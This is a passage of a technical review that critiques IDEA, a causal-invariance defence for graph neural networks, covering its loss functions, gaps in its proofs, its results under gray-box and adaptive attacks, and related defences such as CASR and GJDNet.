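Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for the output of a neural network, so IDEA estimates them with classifiers. The encoder *h* is a GCN that produces a mean and a spread for each node, then draws the representation $z_i$ at random from that range. A classifier *g* predicts the label from $z_i$. A second classifier, $g_d$, also receives the attack domain. The predictive loss is the usual classification loss of *g*:

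$$\mathcal{L}_P = \sum_i L\big(g(z_i), Y_i\big)$$

The node-based invariance loss compares the two classifiers:

$$\mathcal{L}_I = \sum_i L\big(g_d(z_i, D_i), Y_i\big) + \alpha \Big[ L\big(g(z_i), Y_i\big) - L\big(g_d(z_i, D_i), Y_i\big) \Big]$$

The first term trains $g_d$. The bracket measures how much the attack domain improves the prediction, which should be nothing if *z* is invariant.

Proposition 1 justifies the bracket. If *Î* is the estimate of *I*(*Y*; *D* | *Z*) that the two classifiers give, then

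$$\hat{I} - I(Y; D \mid Z) = K_g - K_{g_d}$$

where $K_g$ and $K_{g_d}$ measure how far each classifier's probabilities are from the true ones (both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are never negative). If $g_d$ is exact, *Î* can only overestimate the true value, so reducing *Î* as far as possible reduces the true value as well.

But $g_d$ must be exact first, and the combined loss does not ensure this. Averaged over the data, and writing *H* for remaining uncertainty as before, the loss per node equals

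$$H(Y \mid Z, D) + \alpha\, I(Y; D \mid Z) + \alpha K_g - (\alpha - 1) K_{g_d}$$

When α is at most 1, no error by either classifier can lower the loss. When α is above 1, the loss falls as $g_d$ gets worse. Tao and colleagues tried values of 10, 25, 100 and 150, and used 100 for Cora. With α at 100, if both classifiers give a node's correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss for that node is 0.11. If only $g_d$'s probability falls to 0.1, the loss drops to −217 with no change to the encoder.

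A small α does not solve the problem either. In the molecule example, with exact classifiers, the sum of the predictive and node-based losses favours the functional group alone only if α is above about 50. The standard remedy is to train $g_d$ on its own loss and use the bracket to update only *g* and the encoder. The published algorithm instead updates the encoder and both classifiers together on the total loss. Separating the updates would avoid the problem, but the result would be a different algorithm from the published one.

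The structure-based loss, $\mathcal{L}_E$, has the same form as $\mathcal{L}_I$ but replaces $z_i$ with the representation $z_k$ of a randomly chosen neighbour, while keeping the label and domain of node *i*. The classifier *g* must therefore predict a node's label from its neighbour's representation. This is reasonable in a citation network, where linked papers usually share a topic. In a graph where linked nodes tend to have different labels, it conflicts with the predictive loss, which requires *g* to predict the neighbour's own label from the same representation. The diagram does not justify this requirement, because it has no arrow between $C_i$ and $C_k$, so one node's causal feature carries no information about the other's label.

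### Learned attack domains and the training loop

Sorting attacks by type or strength would give only a few domains, and they might be much alike. IDEA instead trains a further network, the domain learner *s*, to assign each representation to one of a chosen number of domains. Its loss in the 2023 version is

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{D \neq D'} \text{PCC}\big(r^D, r^{D'}\big), \qquad r^D = \mathbb{E}_{i \in D}\big[ z_i \,(g(z_i) - Y_i) \big]$$

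where PCC is the Pearson correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. (The 2024 revision prints the graph representation of domain *D*′ in place of $r^{D'}$, without explaining the change.) The vector $r^D$ averages each node's representation multiplied by its prediction error. For a linear classifier with squared error, training on domain *D* alone would move the weights in the direction opposite to $r^D$. Domains with a low correlation therefore call for different corrections to the classifier.

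Each round of training has seven steps:

1. Sample a batch of nodes and one neighbour for each.
2. Alter the graph with the attack generator. It changes attributes in the same way as FLAG, an adversarial training method, and edges in the same way as EERM.
3. Encode the nodes on both the clean and the attacked graph, and pool the representations.
4. Assign each representation to an attack domain with *s*.
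5. Compute the predictions of *g* and $g_d$, add up $\mathcal{L}_P$, $\mathcal{L}_I$ and $\mathcal{L}_E$, and update the encoder and both classifiers.
6. On a new batch, update the attack generator to raise $\mathcal{L}_P$.
7. On another batch, update the domain learner to lower $\mathcal{L}_D$.

After training, IDEA keeps only the encoder and *g*.

Step 4 undermines the node-based goal. In the causal diagram, the attack domain is a cause of the observed graph. In the algorithm, the domain is computed from the representation, *D* = *s*(*z*), so anyone who knows *z* already knows *D*. It follows that

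$$I(Y; D \mid Z) = 0$$

for every encoder, including one that relies entirely on spurious features. The loss can still have an effect in practice. A classifier of limited flexibility may miss a pattern in *z* that *s* happens to find, and $g_d$ will then outperform *g*. But this reveals a weakness in *g* and not a spurious feature.

The structure-based goal has the opposite problem. A domain computed from $z_i$ will usually carry information about $Y_i$, as in the case where applicants with poor finances are the ones who attack. The label and domain can then be dependent given the neighbour's feature, even if the encoder has found the causal feature perfectly.

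Learned domains can also hide an invariance that exists. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable may introduce spurious correlations and destroy the invariance of interest. Suppose an encoder keeps both features of the molecules, and a domain learner puts molecules whose two features predict the same label in one domain and the rest in another. The functional group predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both laboratories, but 94% of the time in the first domain and 35% in the second.

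IDEA also does not use information about which attack produced each example. Lin and colleagues used additional information of this kind to form environments, but IDEA's domain learner receives only the pooled representations. Giving the domain learner the attack settings instead of these representations would bring the method closer to its own causal diagram.

### The assumptions of Proposition 2

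Tao and colleagues offer Proposition 2 as the theoretical support for IDEA. It uses a simplified model in which the label is a number and every learned step after an initial extractor is linear. In the 2024 version, the assumptions are:

1. The label is *Y* = *Cγ* + ε, where γ is a fixed set of weights and the noise ε is normally distributed with mean zero.
2. An extractor ρ turns the attacked graph into a vector of *m* numbers that keeps all the information in the graph. This vector depends on the causal feature *C* and on non-causal features *N*, which include the attack.
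3. Some function recovers *C* exactly from $\rho(\hat{G})$. The proof treats this function as linear, so a fixed set of weights $v^*$ gives the ideal prediction, *Cγ*.
4. The encoder multiplies $\rho(\hat{G})$ by a matrix *A* of rank *r*, and a linear classifier follows. Together they amount to a single set of weights, *v*.
5. The encoder maximises the combined objective on the training domains.
6. With $M_D = \mathbb{E}_D[\rho\rho^\top]$, the vectors $M_D(v - v^*)$, one for each training domain, are linearly independent and span more than *m* − *r* dimensions.

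Therefore $v = v^*$, and the model is a causally invariant defender for all attack domains. The 2023 version requires only that the noise have a mean of zero and applies the matrix directly to the graph.

The proof studies one vector for each domain:

$$t_D = M_D(v - v^*) - \mathbb{E}_D[\rho\,\varepsilon]$$

Step 1 derives $A\,t_D = 0$ from the training objective, which means that the prediction errors in each domain are uncorrelated with everything the encoder keeps. Step 2 gives an argument that the vectors $t_D$ span more than *m* − *r* dimensions. Step 3 uses the fact that a matrix of rank *r* can send only *m* − *r* dimensions to zero. If *v* differed from $v^*$, the matrix would have to send more than that to zero, so the two must be equal.

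The result is modelled on a theorem for IRM by Arjovsky and colleagues, who could not extend their argument to non-linear models. Tao and colleagues acknowledged the same limit in 2023. The limit is substantial here because the labels in all their experiments are categories (seven in Cora), which do not fit a straight line plus normal noise.

### Recovering the cause from any attacked graph

The third assumption is close to what a defence has to establish. If one function recovers the causal feature from every attacked graph, then applying that function and multiplying the result by γ is already a perfect defence, and training would only have to find it.

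Whether such a function exists depends on the attacker's budget. For example, suppose a node of class A has three neighbours of class A and two of class B, while a node of class B has two of class A and three of class B. If nothing else distinguishes them, an attacker who can swap one edge can make the first node identical to the second. The function would then have to return two different answers for the same input. In general, exact recovery requires that no two graphs with different causal features can be turned into the same graph within the budget.

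This may be true for most nodes when the budget is small and the attributes are informative. But the proposition requires it to be true for every node and every attack, and neither version provides a way to check it.

### Ten domains and the width of the representation

The sixth assumption limits how many dimensions of $\rho(\hat{G})$ the encoder can discard. Ten domains supply ten vectors, which span at most ten dimensions, so *m* − *r*, and therefore the number of discarded dimensions, is at most nine.

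Tao and colleagues used ten domains on Cora, where average accuracy over the clean and attacked graphs was highest, but the paper does not state the width of the representation. The limits for three possible widths are:

| Width *m* | Smallest rank *r* with 10 domains | Smallest rank *r* with 20 domains |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 1 |
| 64 | 55 | 45 |
| 1,433 (one per attribute in Cora) | 1,424 | 1,414 |

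Step 1 requires the prediction errors to be uncorrelated, in every domain, with each dimension the encoder keeps, even one to which the classifier gives zero weight. If a non-causal dimension carries information about the noise in the label, the correct weights fail this requirement, and the encoder has to discard the dimension. Ten domains are therefore enough only if the attacks create at most nine such dimensions. An extractor that kept all the information in Cora would probably need a width closer to that in the last row of the table than to that in the first.

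Rosenfeld and colleagues reached a similar limit for IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues set a slightly stricter one, more than *m* − *r* + *m*/*r* environments, but call their theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. IDEA can therefore succeed on Cora despite the shortage of domains, but the proposition can explain that success only if the encoder keeps almost everything or the representation is narrow.

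The 2023 version counts dimensions across individual nodes instead of domains, which obscures this shortage, and the 2024 proof still counts them that way. Cora's 2,485 nodes may well span hundreds of dimensions, but the averages of ten domains span at most ten.

The domain loss does not guarantee even those ten, although Tao and colleagues present it as the way to make the domain vectors linearly independent. If five domains have the same vector *r* and the other five have −*r*, the sum of the correlations is as low as possible, yet all ten vectors lie on one line. The loss also measures the wrong vectors. In the linear model, $r^D$ equals $A\,t_D$, which Step 1 requires to be zero in every domain, and the correlation between zero vectors is undefined.

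### Gaps in the proof

Taken literally, the sixth assumption contradicts the conclusion. If *v* = $v^*$, every vector $M_D(v - v^*)$ is zero, and zero vectors are not linearly independent. The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues avoids this by using every non-zero vector *x*, rather than *v* − $v^*$, in its dimension requirement, so the condition doesn't depend on what the model has learned, only on the environments.

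Step 1 has a smaller flaw: its justification includes the claim that the label is independent of the model's prediction, which would make the prediction uninformative. The step requires only that, in each domain, the prediction equal the average label for a given representation. This follows if the invariance term is zero and the best classifier is linear. But maximising a sum does not force its invariance term to zero, as the molecule table showed.

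The most important gap is in Step 2, which must show that the differences $t_D$ span enough dimensions. The argument is invalid because it relies on the number of dimensions that each of the two terms spans, which does not determine how many their differences span. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) span two dimensions, but subtracting each vector from itself leaves only zeros. The proof also treats the noise as a constant that does not affect the dimension of $\mathbb{E}_D[\rho\,\varepsilon]$, although the noise varies from node to node and may vary with ρ.

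Noise that is independent of the attacked graph and averages zero would repair the step, because then

$$\mathbb{E}_D[\rho\,\varepsilon] = \mathbb{E}_D[\rho]\;\mathbb{E}_D[\varepsilon] = 0$$

The second term disappears, so $t_D$ has the same span as $M_D(v - v^*)$. The rest of the argument holds if the condition of Arjovsky and colleagues replaces the sixth assumption.

However, this repair can make ordinary regression sufficient. If the noise is independent of the graph, the label is a linear function of $\rho(\hat{G})$ plus unrelated noise. Given enough varied data, regression on the pooled examples would then find $v^*$ without attack domains or invariance goals. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise to be correlated with the non-causal features because that correlation is what misleads ordinary training.

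### When the attacker uses the labels

IDEA's own training attack breaks the independence between the perturbation and the label noise. The generator picks changes that raise the loss on the true labels, which include that noise, so the perturbation can carry information about the noise that the causal feature does not. Kim and colleagues' test on images, described earlier, suggests that real perturbations do carry information about the labels.

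A small example shows what can go wrong. Let *Y* = *C* + ε, and let the graph representation have three entries. The first always records *C* correctly, and the other two are zero on the clean graph. One training attack writes −*Y* into the second entry, and another writes −*Y* into the third. A model could ignore *C* and add up the last two entries with their signs reversed:

| Data | Representation | Ideal prediction | This model's prediction |
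|---|---|---|---|
| First training attack | (*C*, −*Y*, 0) | *C* | *Y* |
| Second training attack | (*C*, 0, −*Y*) | *C* | *Y* |
| Clean graph | (*C*, 0, 0) | *C* | 0 |
| New attack | (*C*, *Y*, 0) | *C* | −*Y* |

The model predicts perfectly in both training domains, better than the ideal defender, because it infers the label from the attacker's changes. It also meets all six assumptions. *C* is recoverable, the representation determines the label, so the attack domain adds no information about it, and the encoder can keep all three dimensions. If the noise has variance σ², the vectors $M_D(v - v^*)$ are (0, −σ², 0) and (0, 0, −σ²), which are linearly independent. Yet the conclusion is false, because the model does not use the causal feature at all, and a new attack can reverse its predictions.

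Proposition 2 as written is therefore false when attacks depend on the labels. Arjovsky and colleagues' condition would exclude the example because it covers the whole difference, including the noise term, and both vectors $t_D$ are zero here.

IDEA has two safeguards that are not part of the proposition. It also trains on clean examples, on which this model would do badly, and it keeps updating the attack, so a generator trained against this model would soon write *Y* instead of −*Y*. Both safeguards make such a solution less likely, but they are features of adversarial training and do not depend on the invariance goals.

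An attacker without access to the labels is easier to handle in theory. If the clean graph is independent of the noise and the changes depend only on that graph, the attacked graph is also independent of the noise. The proof can then use the repair, though ordinary regression would also work.

### When the attack comes after training

The proposition treats each attack domain as a fixed distribution, but an evasion attacker can inspect the finished model before choosing an attack. This makes no difference if *v* equals $v^*$ exactly and the recovery function still works on the new graph, because the prediction is then *Cγ* whatever the attacker does.

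The recovery assumption is stronger when the attacker acts last, because one function must then recover the causal feature under every attack the attacker could choose. If the attack is announced in advance, the function only has to work for that attack. Suppose the causal feature is visible only as a yes-or-no attribute, and an attack reverses this attribute on every node. A defender who expects the attack can undo it, but no single function can recover the feature from both the reversed and the clean graph.

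Real training also never reaches $v^*$ exactly, and an attacker who acts last can exploit the remaining error. Suppose the model gives weights of size 0.01 to 500 non-causal attributes that should have zero weight. If 100 of them change by 1 in random directions, the changes mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by about 0.1. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can choose the directions so that the output moves by 1. The proposition does not bound this error, so measuring it requires attacking the finished model.

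## How IDEA performed under attack and how far the tests can be trusted

Tao and colleagues tested IDEA on five graphs: the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and ogbn-arxiv, a network of Reddit posts, and ogbn-products, which links products that customers buy together. They trained on a random 10% of the nodes, used another 10% for validation and the remaining 80% for testing, and averaged the results over ten runs.

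The ten baselines include two undefended networks, GCN and GAT (which learns how much weight to give each neighbour). ProGNN, STABLE and GARNET clean the graph. RGCN, SimPGCN, Elastic and Soft-Median change how nodes combine messages. FLAG uses adversarial training to defend against changes to node attributes.

IDEA was tested against one poisoning attack, Metattack, and four evasion attacks. Of the evasion attacks, Nettack changed only edges here, while PGD, TDGIA and G-NIA injected nodes. G-NIA trains a network to generate the new nodes. The injection attacks could add 20% more nodes and edges, which on Cora means about 497 fake papers and 1,014 fake citations. The evasion attacks targeted a random 20% of nodes, taken from the test set. In all these tests the attacker was gray-box, as Tao and colleagues use the term, and knew only the model's input and output.

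### Accuracy under gray-box attacks

IDEA had the highest accuracy on every clean graph and under every attack:

| Dataset | IDEA, clean graph | IDEA, range under evasion attacks | IDEA, average | Best baseline, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.4% | 81.2–85.4% | 84.8% | 81.4% (RGCN) |
| Citeseer | 82.0% | 75.9–79.4% | 78.6% | 66.8% (FLAG) |
| Reddit | 90.8% | 81.3–89.1% | 85.4% | 78.9% (FLAG) |
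| ogbn-products | 76.1% | 64.9–74.4% | 69.8% | 58.2% (FLAG) |
| ogbn-arxiv (without Nettack) | 66.7% | 40.5–53.2% | 53.3% | 48.1% (GARNET) |

The averages include results on the clean graph. Under Metattack, IDEA's accuracy on Cora fell from 87.1% on the clean graph to 83.2% when 20% of the edges were changed. GCN fell from 83.6% to 61.6%, and STABLE, the best baseline, fell from 85.6% to 77.8%. The gap was widest on ogbn-products, where IDEA's accuracy was 71.0% and that of the best baseline, Elastic, was 46.3%. Metattack could not run on ogbn-arxiv.

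Nettack lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy on Cora only from 85.0% to 83.0%, so IDEA's 85.4% under the same attack is weak evidence of a good defence. IDEA's 85.3% under G-NIA is much stronger evidence, because that attack reduced GCN's accuracy to 2.3%.

Tao and colleagues also take the small spread of IDEA's scores as evidence that its features predict equally well under every attack. On Citeseer, the standard deviation across the clean and attacked graphs was 2.4 points for IDEA and 7.8 for FLAG. But on Cora, RGCN had a smaller spread than IDEA (1.4 points against 2.7), although RGCN isn't designed to find causal features. IDEA also lost 26 points under G-NIA on ogbn-arxiv.

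### An attack computed on IDEA itself

In the 2024 revision, Tao and colleagues added an adaptive attack, in which a white-box attacker computes the most damaging edge changes on the defended model itself. The last row of this table gives the results for Cora:

| Attack on Cora | GCN | RGCN | FLAG | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 83.6% | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| Nettack | 83.0% | 81.7% | 84.8% | 85.4% |
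| PGD, injecting nodes | 44.2% | 80.5% | 60.2% | 83.6% |
| TDGIA | 20.2% | 79.9% | 57.2% | 81.2% |
| G-NIA | 2.3% | 81.3% | 64.8% | 85.3% |
| Adaptive PGD, changing edges | 18.7% | 14.3% | 36.7% | 53.1% |

RGCN's accuracy barely changed under the four gray-box attacks, but under the adaptive attack it fell below that of the undefended GCN. Steady accuracy under gray-box attacks is therefore poor evidence that a model's features are invariant to attacks in general. IDEA withstood the adaptive attack much better than RGCN but still misclassified almost half of the targets.

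On Citeseer, IDEA scored 44.4% under the adaptive attack, and the next best defence, FLAG, scored 31.1%. On Reddit, IDEA scored 61.7% and RGCN scored 57.5%. This 4.2-point gap is smaller than the standard deviation of IDEA's score, 5.3 points.

The fall from 83.6% under the gray-box PGD attack to 53.1% under the adaptive one does not measure how much an attacker gains by knowing the defence, because the first attack injects new nodes and the second changes edges between existing ones. Tao and colleagues also give a budget of 20% for the first but do not state one for the second. To isolate the effect of knowing the defence, they would have to run the same edge attack twice with the same budget, computing it once on an ordinary GCN and once on IDEA.

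Comparing models within the adaptive test is fairer, but the test covers only three datasets and six baselines. Tao and colleagues left out GAT, GARNET, Elastic and Soft-Median because their code stores edges in a form that makes gradients hard to compute. IDEA may have beaten FLAG simply because the attack changes edges, and IDEA trains against both edge and attribute changes while FLAG trains only against attribute changes.

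A network that ignores edges is another useful comparison, because no edge attack can affect it. In the 2018 experiment described earlier, such a network reached 55.9% on Cora, slightly more than IDEA's 53.1% under the adaptive attack. The comparison is rough because the 2018 experiment used different training and test nodes, but it suggests that a defender who expected an attack this strong might do as well by discarding the edges. Tao and colleagues did not include a baseline that ignores edges.

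### What the ablation removes

Tao and colleagues ran an ablation study on Cora, removing parts of IDEA to find out which ones matter. They tested on the clean graph and under the four gray-box evasion attacks. Accuracy fell when they removed any one of the node-based invariance loss, the structure-based invariance loss and the domain learner's loss, and it fell most when they removed both invariance losses.

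The last variant matters most because it amounts to ordinary adversarial training on the same kind of attacked examples. It did not match the full method, so the invariance losses contribute something beyond the effect of the training attacks. Tao and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from learning causal features.

But the two losses also do something that has nothing to do with attack domains. Suppose the domains carry no useful information, so that the classifier that receives the domain, $g_d$, makes the same predictions as the classifier that does not, *g*. The comparison between them then vanishes, and the full training loss for a node *i* with a neighbour *k* reduces to

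$$2\,L\big(g(z_i), Y_i\big) + L\big(g(z_k), Y_i\big)$$

while the variant without the invariance losses minimises only $L(g(z_i), Y_i)$. The extra term is the neighbour prediction described in the previous section. In a citation network, it is a sensible way to get more out of a few labels, whether or not anyone attacks the graph.

One ablation result fits this explanation well. Tao and colleagues report that the structure-based loss helped especially on the clean graph, where there is no attack to be invariant to.

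A better control would keep both losses but assign the attack domains at random. If that version performed as well as IDEA, the gain could not come from invariance across attacks, while a worse result would make the case for invariance much stronger. Repeating the ablation under the adaptive attack would also help show whether the invariance losses work against an attacker who knows about them, which the existing ablation does not show.

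In the printed formulas, the predictive loss sums over the labelled nodes, but both invariance losses sum over all nodes, even though every term in them requires a label. This may just be loose notation. If the code gave unlabelled nodes provisional labels, IDEA would benefit from the same self-training that Gosch and colleagues found behind earlier gains in adversarial training. If it used the true labels, test labels would have leaked into training, although a network that had seen every label would probably score well above 88% on clean Cora. In either case, removing the invariance losses would also remove the benefit of the extra labels, and the ablation would wrongly attribute that benefit to invariance. Anyone with the training code could check whether it used extra labels.

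The tuning may also have favoured IDEA. When Tao and colleagues compared values of α and numbers of domains on Cora, they reported average accuracy over the clean graph and the four evasion attacks from the main test. If they used that average to choose the settings, they tuned IDEA on the same attacks they tested it against.

### Clean accuracy and plots of the features

IDEA's accuracy on clean graphs is surprisingly high. On Citeseer it scored 82.0%, while no baseline exceeded 75.2%. Tao and colleagues attribute this to causal features, which strongly predict labels.

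The earlier argument about spurious features implies the opposite. Tao and colleagues drew the training and test nodes at random from one graph, so a spurious feature should be about as useful in testing as in training. A model that stops using such features should normally lose clean accuracy, as a molecule classifier does when it stops using the scaffold.

A more ordinary explanation is that IDEA makes better use of scarce labels. Only about 248 of Cora's papers and 211 of Citeseer's had labels for training. A network trained on so few labels easily overfits to accidental patterns. Adding noise to the representation, training on altered copies of the graph and including the neighbour term can all reduce this overfitting. Learning causal features could reduce it too, so high clean accuracy is compatible with IDEA having learned such features but is not evidence that it did.

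In tests of defences that make no causal claims, Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that those with higher clean accuracy tended to be more robust to edge changes.

The second piece of evidence is a set of t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional data in two dimensions so that similar points tend to stay close together. Tao and colleagues plotted four models' representations of Cora, on the clean graph and under G-NIA. IDEA's points formed clusters that matched the paper topics and looked nearly the same on both graphs. Under attack, the clusters of GCN and FLAG broke up. RGCN mixed the topics together.

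These plots agree with the accuracy figures but add little to them, because a model that still classifies 85% of its targets correctly under G-NIA will usually keep the classes apart in its representations. The plots also cannot show why the representations are stable. G-NIA adds nodes but does not change the attributes of existing papers, so a network that ignored edges would produce identical representations for those papers on both graphs, even if it relied on a spurious word in each paper. To tell causal features from spurious ones, researchers need data with a known spurious correlation that they can reverse, and none of these five datasets was built for that.

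### Adaptive attacks as a standard

Before IDEA appeared, Mujkanovic and colleagues showed that ordinary tests can badly overstate how well a defence works. They sorted 49 published defences for graph networks into categories, chose seven, mostly the best-known of each type, and designed an attack against each. Almost all the original papers had used attacks designed without knowledge of the defence, usually computed on a simplified GCN and then transferred to the defended model.

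The custom attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average, and almost half of the defences were less robust than an undefended GCN. Jaccard-GCN, which deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, took about half an hour to break with a first version of the attack.

Breaking SVD-GCN took about three days. This defence replaces the graph's table of edges with a simpler approximation, which filters out most of the edges that a standard attack adds. Gradients computed through this step are unstable, so an attacker who relies on them gets poor guidance and may conclude that the defence works. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the step with an approximation that scores how well each new edge would survive the filter. Their attack reduced accuracy on Cora-ML to below 24% by changing edges equal to 2% of the total.

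Their procedure for testing a new defence has six steps:

1. Work out how the defence operates.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses, for example by transferring attacks from related models or trying every single edge change.
3. Run a gradient-based attack on the defended model.
4. Replace or remove any component that gives the attacker useless gradients, then restore it for the final test.
5. Choose a loss that does not waste changes on nodes the model already gets wrong.
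6. Tune the attack's own settings.

They also kept the strongest attack at each budget and measured how much more accurate each defence was than a network that ignores edges. A defence earns no further credit once its accuracy falls below that network's.

Tao and colleagues clearly carried out the third step, by running PGD on IDEA, but they do not report the others. The fourth could matter because IDEA's encoder draws each representation at random, so a gradient from a single draw is noisy. An attacker could average many draws or use the encoder's mean output instead. The fifth could also matter, since the usual classification loss keeps growing for nodes the model already misclassifies. Any attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, so 53.1% is the most IDEA could score on Cora against the best attack of that kind and budget. A better-designed attack might lower the figure, perhaps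 by a lot.

The 40% average is not an estimate for IDEA, because Mujkanovic and colleagues excluded adversarial training from their study and IDEA is partly an adversarial training method. Its training includes edge changes chosen to fool the current model, which may make it harder to break than a defence that filters edges by a fixed rule.

*Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Li et al., 2024) came closer to the standard by testing its own, different defence against adaptive attacks designed for it. The paper reports good robustness across more than 25,000 attacked graphs.

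### The 2026 benchmark

The largest recent comparison, from Ngo and colleagues in May 2026, focused on another weakness of earlier tests, which was that their set-ups were inconsistent. Of its 453,461 training runs, 354,501 were used to choose model settings before any attack. They then tested seven attacks against undefended networks and nine defences on six graphs, using five random splits for every graph except the largest.

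The first main finding of Ngo and colleagues is that testing on few nodes with many edges makes attacks look more powerful, and models more fragile, than they are in denser networks. Many papers follow Nettack's original recipe, which picks nodes that the model classifies with very high or very low confidence and adds some random ones. This leaves out many nodes with many edges. Ngo and colleagues added the ten correctly classified nodes with the most edges and the ten with the fewest. Even without a defence, attacks succeeded on only 5% to 28% of the nodes with the most edges.

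Tao and colleagues chose targets at random instead of using Nettack's selection method. But the average Cora paper has only about four neighbours, so a random sample contains few highly connected nodes. They also did not report results by number of edges, so IDEA's advantage could be concentrated among papers with one or two citations or spread evenly across the graph.

The second finding is that an attack's success depends on the attacked model's settings. Many earlier papers attacked a network with fixed settings, although anyone using it in practice would tune it. Tuned networks were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but tuning sometimes made them more robust on PubMed. In one case, tuning by Ngo and colleagues changed the success rate of the same attack on the same type of network by about 15% on average. That is more than IDEA's lead over RGCN on Cora, which was at most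 4 points under each of the four gray-box evasion attacks.

Rankings depend heavily on the test, as RGCN's results show. Tao and colleagues found it the best baseline in their evasion tests on Cora. Ngo and colleagues found it the weakest defence on graphs whose linked nodes tend to be alike, with 29% of targets misclassified after one edge change and 56% after five. The two studies used different attacks and targets, so their results don't contradict each other.

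The benchmark results also give reason to doubt that transferred attacks test defences well. The crude attack mentioned earlier, which uses neither gradients nor a substitute model, was the most effective in 19 of 45 evasion settings with defended models. Optimising an attack on an ordinary GCN evidently gives limited help against a different, defended model. A model may therefore score well against a transferred attack more because the attack transfers poorly than because the defence is strong.

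Ngo and colleagues left out fully adaptive attacks to study a practical setting in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy, and their results are the best available for that setting. They did run one attack, PR-BCD, both on a substitute model and directly on defended models, and the results differed only marginally. Mujkanovic and colleagues measured large effects, but they used attacks redesigned for each defence, so the two findings are compatible.

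None of the nine defences in the benchmark learns invariant or causal features. They are Jaccard-GCN, GARNET, GRAND, GCORN, NoisyGNN, GNNGuard, RGCN, Elastic and RUNG. The benchmark also does not include FLAG, the closest conventional rival to IDEA.

Ma's 2024 survey describes IDEA's two invariance goals and repeats its linear guarantee, but does not include the objections raised in the previous section. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent re-test of IDEA, so the evidence for its performance comes from its developers' own experiments. A re-test could start with the edge attack from the adaptive experiment, at several stated budgets, and run it against IDEA, the same model with random domains, and adversarial training on the same edge and attribute changes. It should also keep the test nodes out of the training graph, so that memorising the clean graph is not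 mistaken for robustness.

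## Defences that select stable subgraphs or edges

IDEA extracts its features from the neighbourhood as the attacker left it. Other defences first select a part of the graph to trust, by extracting a subgraph or dropping suspicious edges, and then predict from that part. Because they make this selection after the attack, they depend heavily on the fourth premise of the argument for invariant defences, that a model can still extract the causal feature from an attacked graph.

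### Subgraphs that survive intervention

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Causality-Aligned Structure Rationalization Scheme Against Adversarial Biased Perturbations*, developed CASR for graph classification. They assume that an attack adds spurious shortcuts but leaves in place a rationale, their term for the causal subgraph. 郭 (2025), in *基于因果推理的对抗防御方法*, a lecture on causal defences at the Beijing Institute of Technology, describes three stages:

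1. Several graph editors, trained against the GNN as in EERM, add, delete and rewire edges to produce different versions of each training graph. Each version counts as an environment.
2. An encoder extracts a rationale from each version and a classifier predicts the label from it. Together they minimise the same kind of objective as DIR: the mean loss across interventions plus β times its variance.
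3. A feedback step compares the predictions before and after an intervention and estimates how uncertain the rationale still is. It then picks the next intervention that should be most informative.

The main addition to these earlier methods is the way CASR chooses its interventions.

CASR uses invariance in the defined sense, since it looks for a subgraph whose relation to the label is the same in all environments. But it enforces this by penalising the variance of the losses, and a heavy penalty can select a worse model. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.2 on clean graphs and 0.6 on edited ones, while another has a loss of 0.65 on both. The objective adds β times the variance to the mean loss, so with β = 10 it is 0.4 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.8 for the first model and 0.65 for the second. Training would select the second model, although its loss is higher on both clean and edited graphs.

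Das and Tong write that the relation between a graph's rationale and its label is "viewed as invariant, by definition". That is true of the ideal rationale, but a trained encoder may extract a different subgraph. Calling that subgraph a "rationale" can hide the assumption that its relation to the label is also invariant.

Jia and colleagues tested CASR on one synthetic and six real datasets under five attacks, including random edits, rewiring and an attack on the graph's spectrum (the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes its edges). According to 郭, CASR was more accurate than every baseline, including VREx, under all five. These attacks are general-purpose, and 郭 mentions none designed to defeat CASR. Reducing the share of shortcuts in the data did not always improve accuracy, which complicates the causal explanation. 郭 suggests that shortcuts and causal patterns can interact, and warns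 that CASR's strong assumptions about causal structure may limit how well it generalises.

### Neighbours that fit the usual pattern

*GJDNet* (June 2026) claims that attacks go against a graph's usual pattern, linking nodes that differ where linked nodes are usually alike, and nodes that are alike where linked nodes usually differ. The defence, also called GJDNet, therefore looks for neighbours that are inconsistent with the rest of the neighbourhood.

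The defence first turns each node's attributes into three short vectors, each meant to capture a different reason for a link. For each vector, it measures how similar a node is to every neighbour, on a scale from −1 to 1. It then drops any neighbour whose similarity is too far above or below a typical value. This value is the median if a few very low similarities pull the mean below the median, and the mean otherwise.

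Suppose a node has seven neighbours with similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and −0.1, and the permitted distance is 0.8. The mean is 0.69, so a filter based on the mean would keep the last neighbour. GJDNet uses the median, which is 0.8, and drops the last neighbour because its similarity is 0.9 below that. Each remaining edge then divides its weight among the three vectors, which should confine the damage from any false neighbour the filter misses.

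The classifier adds a second safeguard. Training pulls the nodes of each class together and pushes the class centres apart. Each class then occupies a sphere just large enough to hold its labelled nodes, and the model can leave nodes outside all the spheres unclassified.

The experiments covered eight graphs. The main attack, Min-Max, changes edges across the whole graph to raise the model's loss. This table gives the accuracy on five of the graphs, with the best result of any of the nine other models for comparison:

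| Graph | GJDNet, clean | Best other model, clean | GJDNet, 25% of edges changed | Best other model, 25% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.6% | 84.5% | 77.7% | 75.2% |
| PubMed | 88.2% | 87.5% | 68.0% | 77.1% |
| Amazon Photo | 96.4% | 93.8% | 74.9% | 71.4% |
| Texas | 66.7% | 58.3% | 60.5% | 53.8% |
| Actor | 33.4% | 31.0% | 28.6% | 28.4% |

Much of GJDNet's lead under attack already existed on the clean graphs. On Cora it lost 7.9 points under attack, slightly more than the 7.7 lost by SimPGCN, the next-best model under attack. On PubMed it lost 20 points and SimPGCN lost 10. The results on Texas, where linked nodes usually differ, are more impressive because many older defences assume that linked nodes are similar.

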